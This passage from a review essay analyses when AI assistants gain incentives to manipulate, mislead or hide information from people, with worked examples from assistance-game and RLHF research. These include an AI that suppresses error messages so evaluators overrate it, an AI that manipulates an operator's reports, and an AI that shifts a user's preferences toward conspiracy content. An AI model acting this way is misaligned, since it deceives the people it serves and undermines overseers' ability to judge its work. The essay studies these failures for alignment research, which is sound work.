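Alternatively, it could treat the person as rationally pursuing a compound reward function. The standard game excludes this function because it depends on what the AI did at the start, whereas rewards in the game depend only on the current state and current actions. But if the state includes a record of whether the AI has drugged the person, as it would if the drug left a physical trace, then the compound function depends only on the current state and the game allows it.

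If the designer does allow it, then under the AI's own assumptions it is only learning a fixed fact about the person, not rigging the result. Armstrong listed three objections. First, the person doesn't have this compound reward function. Second, the AI still chooses in practice which half applies, and it will choose the one that is easier to maximise. Third, rescaling either half or adding a constant leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, so the choice again depends on the prior.

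Armstrong noticed that the last objection might help with the one before it. If the prior gave the two halves comparable value, the AI would have no reason to prefer either. The trouble is that "compound" is not a natural category. Call the two simple reward functions R₁ and R₂, and define

R₃ = R₁ if the AI manipulates, otherwise R₂
R₄ = R₂ if the AI manipulates, otherwise R₁.

R₃ and R₄ look compound, but that depends on which terms are taken as basic. Someone who started with R₃ and R₄ would describe R₁ as "R₃ if the AI manipulates, otherwise R₄", and would think R₁ was the compound one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour words "grue" and "bleen" raise the same difficulty for predictions about ordinary colours. Preferring simple descriptions may not favour people, since a creature that only wants its opioid receptors stimulated is much simpler than a human being.

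Ordinary wants are often conditional too, so a designer can't simply forbid compound reward functions. In the 2020 exchange, Armstrong gave the example of a patient who wants an operation only if they consent to it. An AI that served this wish would have a reason to talk the patient into consenting. Hunger is similar, because people want food when hungry and none when full, although this can also be described simply as "keep hunger low". He also compared heroin with strawberries. An AI may reasonably encourage someone to try a fruit they expect to dislike if it knows they will come to love it. A sufficiently powerful AI might treat persuading and forcing as nearly the same unless a designer had found a way to specify the difference.

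A commenter on the post objected that an assistance game may be unable to represent manipulation. The AI sees the whole state of the world but can't see the person's reward parameter, so the person's inner state must lie outside what the game calls the state. A realistic version would need a hidden part of the person that the AI's actions can alter. The objection supports Shah's narrow claim, because the AI can't rig a reward that no action can alter. It also supports Armstrong's worry, because an AI that solved the game couldn't represent what heroin does to someone.

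### What Shah and Armstrong agreed on

Armstrong and Shah were closer to agreement by the end of their 2020 exchange. Armstrong added a note to his reply saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah. Shah explained that his comment was only about rigging a learning process when the prior over rewards is fixed. He meant that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig the learning relative to that game's own prior, not that writing down an assistance game makes an AI safe. If the prior or the update rule is bad, the AI may well behave badly, but there is no particular reason to expect rigging to be the cause.

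Shah also accepted much of what Armstrong had said about the assumptions. He agreed that updating over every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational would be very strange and probably unsafe, and that assistance games do not come close to handling people whose preferences change as they learn.

Armstrong agreed that no rigging occurs if the prior and the updating concern things beyond the AI's influence, which is the theorem that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. But he warned that a process can appear to meet this condition and still be riggable. For example, an AI might start with even odds on "people want cake" and "people want death" and update on what the programmer says. If it can control the programmer, it can rig the process, like the delivery robot that could force its user to say "home".

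That leaves little disagreement about the mathematics. A correctly solved assistance game with one human model does not contain the mismatch, and Armstrong's heroin model does not depend on it. The two sides still differed in emphasis, over how much the absence of rigging should reassure a designer when the assumptions that link behaviour to reward may be wrong.

### A wrong prior over two operators

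Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give an example in which an assistance-game AI has one model of the person, considers more than one kind of person, and still does worse than if it had shut down. A human operator wants one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each with equal probability. The AI can first manipulate the operator. The operator then reports a number, and the AI picks an action.

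Without manipulation, the operator's report is accurate. When manipulated, one kind of operator reports the next number up, with 2 wrapping around to 0. An AI that expects this shift can undo it, so the manipulated report is as informative as an accurate one. Carey and Everitt say at one point that a second kind of operator reports accurately even when manipulated, but the policy they give for the AI fits an operator whose report shifts one number down. Under either description, an AI that corrects the second operator's manipulated report for an upward shift picks the wrong action every time.

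| What the AI does | Expected value if it is right about the operator | Expected value if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates and corrects for the expected shift | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Does not manipulate and follows the report | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Shuts down | 0 | 0 |

The AI manipulates because it expects a slight gain, but it loses heavily if its prior favours the wrong operator, so it must be fairly confident before it takes the risk. If successful manipulation were worth 0.1 more than following an honest report, the AI would need to be about 93 per cent sure which operator it faced. The danger is therefore greatest when an AI is confident in a wrong model of people.

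P and Q agree in this example, because the AI uses the same probabilities for the two kinds of operator when it forecasts the report and when it interprets it. Removing every mismatch between P and Q would therefore not fix this fault. Leaving the operator alone and following the report gives 2/3 with either kind of operator, so that policy does not depend on knowing how manipulation affects people.

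Carey and Everitt also prove a more favourable result, that an assistance-game AI will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. The AI must be able to infer the person's values from what it observes, its decision must reliably control whether it shuts down, and it must know what the person has seen, apart from their private values. The person must also never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that these conditions hold only in restricted circumstances. The first requires the AI to have already solved the inference problem, and the AI in the heroin model was certain that it had.

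## Manipulation incentives that remain when the two models agree

The AI in Carey and Everitt's example did harm because it was wrong about the operator. An AI with a single, accurate model of a person can still have reasons to control what that person sees, believes or wants. Only some of that control would benefit the person.

### Hiding things from someone the AI is helping

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the human and the AI each see only part of it, and the AI's actions can affect what the human sees. The AI uses the human's actual policy both to predict what the human will do and to learn what the human wants, so P and Q agree. Most of the results concern optimal policy pairs.

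An action interferes with observations if the AI could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first alone by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the other way round. For example, a full list of files is more informative than the same list with some names removed.

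Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form calibrated beliefs. Interference leaves such a person less certain but not systematically wrong, though few real users know an assistant's policy that well.

If the AI knows nothing that the human doesn't, it never needs to interfere. In the paper's example, an AI installs CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it has an expected score of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the human does nothing and scores 0. If the AI switches logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an expected score of 0.5. The optimal AI therefore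 switches logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. The general result holds because a human who receives extra information can always scramble it privately and act as before, so the information cannot lower the best achievable score.

The result changes when the AI knows something it cannot tell the human. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The AI knows which versions work with the other software on the machine, but it can only remove versions from the list. If the list has three versions and only one works, a human who sees all three has to guess and picks the working one a third of the time. If the AI removes the other two, the human succeeds every time. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal policy pair in this game includes interference, even though the human plays optimally and takes the list at face value.

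This seems to contradict a classic result in decision theory, that a single decision-maker never does worse by having more information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by also defining interference for whole policies. A person who doesn't know why versions are missing has lost information, but one who knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that won't work has gained some, because the short list shows which ones will. Every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair in which the AI's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. The policy-level definition also counts an AI as interfering if it knows a door is locked and doesn't bother to try the handle while the human is watching, because trying it would have given the human more information with no downside.

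The AI also does not need to remove anything if it can send the human unlimited free messages. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

### Misleading someone to learn what they want

In the next example, the human has private information and the AI has none. The human is choosing between two computers for a job. The human cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and less about which company made an ordinary processor. Later the AI will have to choose a computer for the human, so it needs to know which kind the human prefers.

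Suppose both computers on offer have ordinary processors. The human picks the preferred maker, so the AI learns nothing about the more important question of which kind of processor the human prefers. But the AI can alter the display so that one computer seems to have a graphics processor. The human then chooses by processor, and the AI learns the preference.

A correct first choice is worth 1 and a correct later choice is worth 10. If the AI starts at even odds, an honest display is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. The altered display is worth 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, because the human has an even chance of getting the preferred maker but the AI is sure to choose correctly later. Like the heroin AI, this AI acts for the sake of the human's response. But here the response is real evidence, and the AI gains by becoming more certain, whichever answer it gets.

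This incentive disappears if the human plays optimally. The human could pick the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors" and the second to mean the opposite, which also scores 10.5 without any trick. Few people would do this without agreeing on the code beforehand. Emmons and colleagues therefore consider humans who act naively, taking the best immediate reward whenever their choice doesn't affect the state of the world. They prove that in this game every optimal policy pair has either a human who doesn't act naively or an AI that interferes, and in this case the AI interferes even by the whole-policy definition. Letting the AI send messages to the human doesn't help, because the human has the missing information. If both can send messages freely, there is an optimal pair in which the human acts naively and the AI is honest.

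An AI could just ask, though Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be a burden when there are many decisions. The example also gives honesty no value. If the human's reward function included a penalty of more than 4.5 for being misled, altering the display would no longer be worthwhile.

### Leaving out detail because people make mistakes

A person who sometimes chooses badly gives the AI another reason to withhold information. Suppose the human must run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 7 or 1, with equal probability. The AI can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that identifies only the better setting. The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

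With the manual, the human picks the better setting 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. The expected score is

0.5 × 7 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.731 = 3.86.

With the summary, the human values the better setting at its average, 4, and picks it 98.2 per cent of the time, so the expected score is 4 × 0.982 = 3.93. The AI therefore shows the summary.

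The incentive depends on how rational the human is, which β measures. At β = 0.1, the manual scores 2.60 and the summary 2.39. Emmons and colleagues prove that full information is always at least as good when β is low enough. When β is high enough, detail that never changes which option is best lowers the expected score. An optimal human would pick the better setting and score 4 with either page, so the incentive would disappear. Letting the players exchange messages doesn't remove the incentive, because neither knows anything the other doesn't.

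Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The result comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Someone who has just read that the first setting is better would probably choose it, however small the difference. The summary has no advantage for such a person, and the AI withholds the detail because the one model it uses in both roles is misspecified.

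### When hiding helps and when it hurts

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding things has both an advantage and a disadvantage. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the AI sees the second quality of some of them. The AI hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by Boltzmann rationality, using only the first quality. The AI does best by hiding the products whose second quality it expects to be lowest, counting any it cannot see as 0.5.

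If the AI sees the second quality of two products, the rules give these average scores for the least and most rational humans possible:

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

An AI helping someone who chooses at random should hide all but one product, effectively making the choice itself. If the person chooses carefully, it should hide only one product, because hiding a product also wastes some of the person's knowledge. Simulations with nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 30,000 trials for each setting, showed the same trade-off. Every hidden product lowered the score when the AI had no private information, but hiding products became more beneficial as the AI knew more.

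All the interference in these examples benefits the human on average, because the AI and the human share the same reward. So it is not manipulation as the term has been used so far, which requires a gain that does not come from serving the person. But a user who finds that an assistant has hidden something can't easily tell whether it was helping. Emmons and colleagues expect that real assistants may interfere for both good and bad reasons.

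### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when evaluators see only part of what the AI did. The evaluators read a log, form a belief about what happened and prefer whichever episode seems more valuable. The training method assumes that they saw everything. It therefore learns a reward that measures how good an episode looks to them, and trains the AI to maximise that reward.

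In one of the paper's examples, installing some drivers is worth 1. The AI can then try to install CUDA, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The AI can also suppress error messages, and evaluators dislike a hidden failure by a further 1. Suppose the installation works half the time. If the AI leaves error messages on, the true value is

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5,

and it also looks like 3.5, since the log shows any failure. If the AI suppresses them, the true value is

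0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0.

After a hidden failure, however, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. Suppose the evaluators think it equally likely that the AI stopped there, for a total of 1, or that it hid a failure, for a total of −5. They value the episode at −2, so suppressing errors looks as if it is worth

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. Moderate suspicion doesn't prevent this, because hiding failures looks better to evaluators than showing them unless they put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6. An evaluator who knew that the AI always suppressed errors would put that chance at 1 and rate the policy at its true value of 3.0. Emmons and colleagues' assurance about calibrated beliefs depends on evaluators having this knowledge.

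Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it looks better to evaluators than the truly best policy does and makes them overestimate the AI's performance by more on average. Here the overestimate is 1.5, compared with 0 for the policy that leaves errors visible.

The definition doesn't require the AI to intend anything or to know what evaluators believe. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan pointed out that whether a policy counts as deceptive therefore depends partly on how badly people form beliefs. Emmons, who worked on both papers, imagined a robot that opens a fridge door and somehow convinces its owner that it has cleaned the house. Training would favour this behaviour only if it earned better ratings. In that case Emmons would call the behaviour deception, even if the robot had found it by trial and error. Filan also worried that a policy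 could count as deceptive just for telling people less than an ideal policy would. Emmons replied that the researchers had considered comparing against other policies, but thought that letting people choose the comparison freely would make the definition too easy to misuse.

The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the AI gives up real value to stop evaluators underestimating it. Emmons illustrates both faults with a child told to clean the house. The child commits deceptive inflation by sweeping the dirt under the couch, and overjustification by carrying the broom through the living room to be noticed while the parents are trying to watch television. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that scores highest under RLHF is not really the best, and the best policy does not score highest under RLHF, then the highest-scoring policy must show at least one of these faults. The theorem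 assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

The fault here is a single wrong model, which Lang and colleagues call misspecification. Standard RLHF treats evaluators as if they had seen everything, so it wrongly takes their ratings to describe what the AI did rather than what the log showed. With unlimited data, the learned reward function predicts evaluators' comparisons perfectly, so an engineer who compared P with Q on those comparisons would find no mismatch. Modelling evaluators' beliefs may fix this in some cases. Lang and colleagues note that later experiments found similar behaviour in language models trained on people's feedback.

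### When the AI can change what people want

The results so far assume that what a person wants stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* studies an AI that can change those wants. In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Initially, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at +10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI later leaves him alone, his original preferences return.

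Over ten steps, the two simplest policies score as follows:

| Whose preferences judge the ten steps | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | +800 | +100 |
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | +100 |
| Bob's as a conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | −1,000 |

An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will accept the initial −100 if it plans at least three steps ahead. According to the paper, recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning do something similar, because they count each click as the user's judgement at the time.

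P and Q can both be perfect here, because the paper assumes that the AI knows every reward function Bob could have and exactly how its actions change which one he has. It has nothing left to infer or predict. The theorems about uninfluenceable learning don't help either, since they concern what an AI learns about a fixed fact. The AI can use accurate models to predict that Bob will be pleased, but not to decide whether that pleasure should count.

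The paper gives a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is lying tired on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's later ones, and no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

Judging everything by the person's initial preferences has other problems. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would turn him back if he changed his mind. The AI can also push people away from the preferences it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. To serve this ambition, the AI encourages him to become one, and it keeps him at it even after he comes to hate being a poet.

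The paper compares eight objectives and finds a flaw in each. Judging by the person's final preferences gives the AI the most freedom, since it can ignore everything they wanted before. Looking only one step ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob, but the AI still has an incentive to show clickbait, which earns reward immediately and reduces the user's trust later. Using the preferences the person would have developed without the AI gives up the chance to help them develop better ones. The most cautious objective, which the paper proposes, allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects both versions of Bob, but in his case and Diana's it permits only inaction.

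A designer might instead treat the person's current preferences as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function that depends on them, much as Armstrong considered recording whether someone had been drugged. The paper replies that the designer must still choose whether to judge each step by the preferences the person has before it, after it or at some other time.

People may also have preferences about how their preferences change, which the paper's framework can express only indirectly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) includes these meta-preferences explicitly, as limits on which policies an AI may follow, including how far it may shift what someone wants or believes. The AI could then treat Bob and Diana differently, but it would still have to learn the meta-preferences from people it can influence.

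The table lists the main cases in which an AI has a reason to influence someone without any disagreement between P and Q.

| Result | Cause | Must P and Q differ? | Is the person harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing software versions that won't work | The AI knows something it cannot say | No | No, they choose better |
| Altering the display of computers | The human's ordinary choices don't reveal what the AI needs to know | No | They may lose on the first choice but gain overall, if they don't mind being misled |
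| Showing a summary instead of the manual | The human makes more mistakes when the options are close in value | No | No, if the Boltzmann model is right |
| Suppressing error messages under RLHF | The training method assumes that evaluators saw everything | No | Yes, they get 3.0 instead of 3.5 |
| Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | The objective counts the satisfaction of preferences that the AI created | No | Yes by his original preferences, no by his new ones |

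## Experiments with simulated and real human partners

Most of the examples so far involve a few actions and a person whose wants fit into a short table. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant, AssistanceZero, for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and tested it with real people. Earlier work on assistance games had used fewer than 20 goals. AssistanceZero uses one part of a neural network to infer what the person wants and another to predict what the person will do, so it is a practical example of a system that could have a mismatch between P and Q.

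### The Minecraft task

In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of cubic blocks, a person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint of the house. Either player can move, place a block or break one. Both score +1 for every correct placement or removal and −1 for every incorrect one.

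The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. The researchers then rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a bonus for correct ones, and the best version built 7 per cent of the house. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, because it may gain by stopping the person from placing blocks that it could place itself. That incentive would exist even if P and Q agreed.

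AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its network takes the game's history so far as input and has four outputs. Two come from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. One of these suggests actions, and the other estimates how many points are still to come. The goal output gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the finished house, which is the assistant's posterior. The human-action output predicts what the person will do next, so it serves as P.

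To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. In each one, it picks an action, samples a human action from the human-action output, and uses the goal output to estimate how many points the two actions would earn. It then repeats this from the new position. As in Taylor's formula, the assistant evaluates later outcomes using the estimate of the person's goal that it expects to have after the person has responded.

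### Why training on one simulated person keeps the outputs consistent

Both outputs learn from the same games, in which a program plays the part of the person and follows a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Training compares the goal output with the blueprint, and the human-action output with the program's actions. If training were perfect, both outputs would give correct probabilities for the same mixture of blueprints and actions, so P and Q would agree and conservation of expected evidence would hold.

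Before that point, nothing forces the outputs to agree. Each has its own measure of error, and the goal output has a second that keeps it close to its earlier predictions so that it doesn't fit the most recent houses too closely. Imperfect training could therefore leave a mismatch, which Shah's phrase "at optimality" does not rule out. An engineer could check by averaging the goal output over the actions that the human-action output predicts. If the outputs are consistent, this average equals the assistant's current estimate.

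The design limits the damage a mismatch could do, partly because the output that estimates future points learns from the points actually scored, which depend on the real blueprint. An assistant that steered itself towards believing the blueprint was for an easy house would score badly on the real one.

The other feature is a method of scoring moves that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend for games like this one. It scores the assistant's own block using the assistant's current beliefs, not the beliefs it would hold after the person's next action. They prefer this method because it reduces random variation, and they note that both methods give the same average. That is true only if the two outputs agree. If they disagreed, the recommended method would stop a predictable change in the assistant's beliefs from counting toward the value of its current block, although the change could still affect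 how it valued later blocks.

When an assistant trained with a simulated human works with a real person, its inferences about what the person wants and its predictions of how they will react still describe the simulated human. The two can agree with each other and both be wrong, so the choice of simulated human matters a lot.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight programs that simulate human players. They recorded five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player helping. Two of the programs learned only to score points, without the recordings. One of these, trained with PPO and some added randomness, approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three others imitated the recordings, and the last three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL.

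The researchers measured each program's fit to real people with cross entropy, which is lower when the program gives a higher probability to what people did.

| Simulated person | Cross entropy, people building alone | Cross entropy, people with a helper | House finished after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation of solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
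| Imitation of helped games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation of all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, helped games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross entropy of 1.89 means that the program typically gave a probability of about 15 per cent to the action the person took. The PPO program typically gave that action a probability of about one in 200,000. The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, and a program that considered them all equally likely would have a cross entropy of about 10. The PPO program did worse than this because it gave high probabilities to actions that people did not take.

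The program that imitated all the games predicted single actions best, but it had finished only 41 per cent of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80 per cent for real people, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The piKL program trained on all the games predicted single actions slightly less well but built at nearly the human pace, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it for their main experiments.

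They also trained one assistant with each program and tested it with all the others, for 100 games per pair. In most pairs, the assistant reduced the simulated person's work without reducing how much of the house was built. The assistants trained on the piKL programs did best, and those trained on the PPO and AlphaZero programs did worst. This test changes the person the assistant works with, but both of the assistant's outputs still come from a single training program, so it measures the harm from a misspecified model of the person, not from a mismatch between the models used for inference and prediction.

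### Sixteen people and a blueprint

With the chosen program as its partner, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. A comparison assistant, trained to imitate a human helper roughly as companies first train chatbots, built 3 per cent and cut the partner's actions only to 241.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections.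 After a person broke one wrong block, it would break others like it.

So an assistant with one model of the person can be useful to people whom the model describes imperfectly. The study provides less evidence about manipulation, because the participants were copying a blueprint the researchers had given them. The assistant could influence them only by moving around and by placing or breaking blocks, and nothing it did could make them endorse a different house.

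### A robot that cannot be corrected

Lazarski and Fisac describe a robot that holds two models of the person. The person and the robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and only the person knows the target. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will place the third block and the robot the fourth. The target is either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

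The robot infers the target by assuming that the person acts as if working alone, without considering what the robot might learn. But when it evaluates its own actions, it assumes that both of them will know the target and cooperate perfectly from then on.

Let b be the robot's prior probability for the wide shape, and suppose the person places a block at the side. A perfectly rational person working alone towards the wide shape would always do this. One working towards the tall shape could start with either block, so the robot assumes that they choose the side half the time. Bayes' rule gives

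probability of the wide shape = b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is a ceiling because assuming the person is even more rational cannot raise it, and the side block is the best evidence the person can give for the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac show that such a ceiling appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another.

After the person places a block at the side, the robot does the same only if it thinks the wide shape is more likely than not, which requires 2b/(1 + b) > ½, or b > 1/3. If b is 0.2, the person's side block raises the probability of the wide shape only to 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and adds the side block, so someone who wants the wide shape gets the tall one either way.

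### How much of the failure comes from mismatch

In this example, the robot's forecast of the person's future behaviour does not affect its choice. The game ends with the robot's block, so there is no later human action for its second model to predict.

Lazarski and Fisac's repair confirms this, because it changes only the inference model. Their improved robot assumes that the person chooses a block partly to show the original robot which shape they want. Under that assumption, someone who wants the tall shape will start with the top block, which leaves no doubt, and only someone who wants the wide shape will start with a side block. The improved robot therefore treats a side block as certain evidence for the wide shape, whatever its prior. It still values actions as if both players will know the target afterwards. In the games covered by Lazarski and Fisac's main theorem, both players do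 know it, because the person's first action reveals the target without any loss of reward.

In a longer game, the same assumption could also cause a different harm. A robot that expects to know the target by the next step has no reason to do anything to find it out. This is the opposite of the heroin AI's problem, which was having too much reason to seek a response from the person.

The original robot's inference is also correct for someone who really does work as if alone. Lazarski and Fisac's scores, with b = 0.2 and perfectly rational players, give these averages:

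| | Person works as if alone | Person signals the target |
|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Improved robot | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The improved robot does worse with people who don't signal, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot misreads them. At this prior, it is the better choice only if more than half of people signal.

It is uncertain whether a real person would signal by starting with the top block. The person has a reason to signal only because the original robot sometimes makes mistakes, and starting with the top block makes a mistake less likely. If the original robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by starting with the top block. At β = 10 the gain is about 0.003 points, which a real person could easily overlook. Lazarski and Fisac evaluated the method by calculating the robot's beliefs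 in this example, without human participants.

### An earlier finding against reading signals

Evidence from people supports the opposite conclusion. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" robot, which assumes that people simply pursue their goals, with a "pedagogic" one, which assumes that they are trying to teach it. The paper proves that a literal robot working with someone who is teaching does at least as well, on average, as a pedagogic robot working with someone who isn't. A person who adapts to the literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't, and the literal robot is the best response to someone who isn't teaching. The scores in the table fit this result: the original robot scores 1.6 with someone who signals, and the improved robot scores 1.2 with someone who doesn't.

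Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which sixty people crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points when stepped on. One group scored only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. The robots had to infer from the routes which colours were safe.

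The literal robot was more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is surprising because the pedagogic model predicted these people's routes better than the literal one did. Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a similar mixture of pedagogic and literal people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour did not help.

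With nine invented observations, they prove a point that Steinhardt and Evans also made, that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring what people want. Three people want A and six want B. An ambiguous action occurs one time in three under either want. One model states these frequencies correctly, while another wrongly says that people who want B take the ambiguous action two times in three. If the robot starts at even odds, the correct model gives a probability of (½)³ = 0.125 to the true wants behind the three ambiguous actions. The wrong model gives ⅓ × ⅔ × ⅔ = 0.148. (The paper prints one factor of ⅔ too many, which would reverse the comparison.)

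However, the example depends on a bad prior. The prior gives even odds that a person wants B, when two thirds of these people do, and the wrong model's error happens to compensate for this. With the right prior, the correct model scores 0.148 and the wrong one 0.128. The general claim still holds, because a model may misjudge habits that are unrelated to what people want, and so predict badly but infer well.

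This gives designers a reason to keep a simple Q alongside a more accurate P, which creates a mismatch between the two. Milli and Dragan's robots only watched, so they had no opportunity to exploit such a mismatch.

Lazarski and Fisac answer that a robot gives people more control if it reads their signals, even when its model of them is inaccurate. Someone who learns the code can get either shape from the improved robot, but at b = 0.2 nobody can get the wide shape from the original. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's result, which concerns how well a robot does with people as they already behave.

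### Feedback from people who misunderstand the situation

People can also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about the world. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University. The participants helped plan a route for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. They never saw the elf move, so they could not learn from the results.

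Some participants saw grassy ground and others saw ice. The researchers then told each participant, at random, either that the ground was stable and cliff edges were safe, or that the ground was slippery and Elfie might slide off. Everyone had the same goal. The participants estimated the risk of a route close to the edge and then gave feedback in three ways: they chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles to stop Elfie and force a new plan.

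The instructions changed both the estimates of risk and the feedback. The part of the effect that passed through perceived risk was 0.59 standard deviations of the feedback score on grass (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on ice (0.15 to 0.55). Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons may not avoid the problem.

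The instructions also had a direct effect, of 0.48 on grass and 0.66 on ice, that perceived risk did not explain. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the wording described the ground and did not recommend a route. The researchers randomised the instructions but not participants' beliefs, so the split between the direct effect and the effect through perceived risk is less certain than the finding that the instructions changed the feedback.

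A system that assumed everyone knew the true state of the ground would misread this feedback, just as it would misread the walk to the closed café, because its single Q would be misspecified. But a forecaster fitted to the same feedback could learn how a warning about ice changes people's answers, and an AI that combined that forecaster with the old Q would have a mismatch between its two models. If the AI also wrote the instructions, it could choose the ones that produced convenient feedback. No AI learned or acted in the trial, so the trial shows that people's feedback can be shifted this way but not that an AI would shift it.

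### A dieter who seems to like doughnuts

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) simulates a dieter much like the Doritos owner from the pantry example. The dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. An impulsive system values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0. A deliberate system values them at −1 and 1, but incurs a penalty ψ if it overrules the impulse. Choosing the smoothie is therefore worth 1 − ψ and choosing the doughnut −1, so the dieter takes the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2.

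The impulsive system also gives less weight to the future. Peysakhovich's simulation used discount factors of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one. With those values, a dieter choosing a snack for tomorrow takes the smoothie if ψ is at most 3.3. At ψ = 3, the dieter eats a doughnut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow. No one with a single stable reward function and a fixed discount factor would do both.

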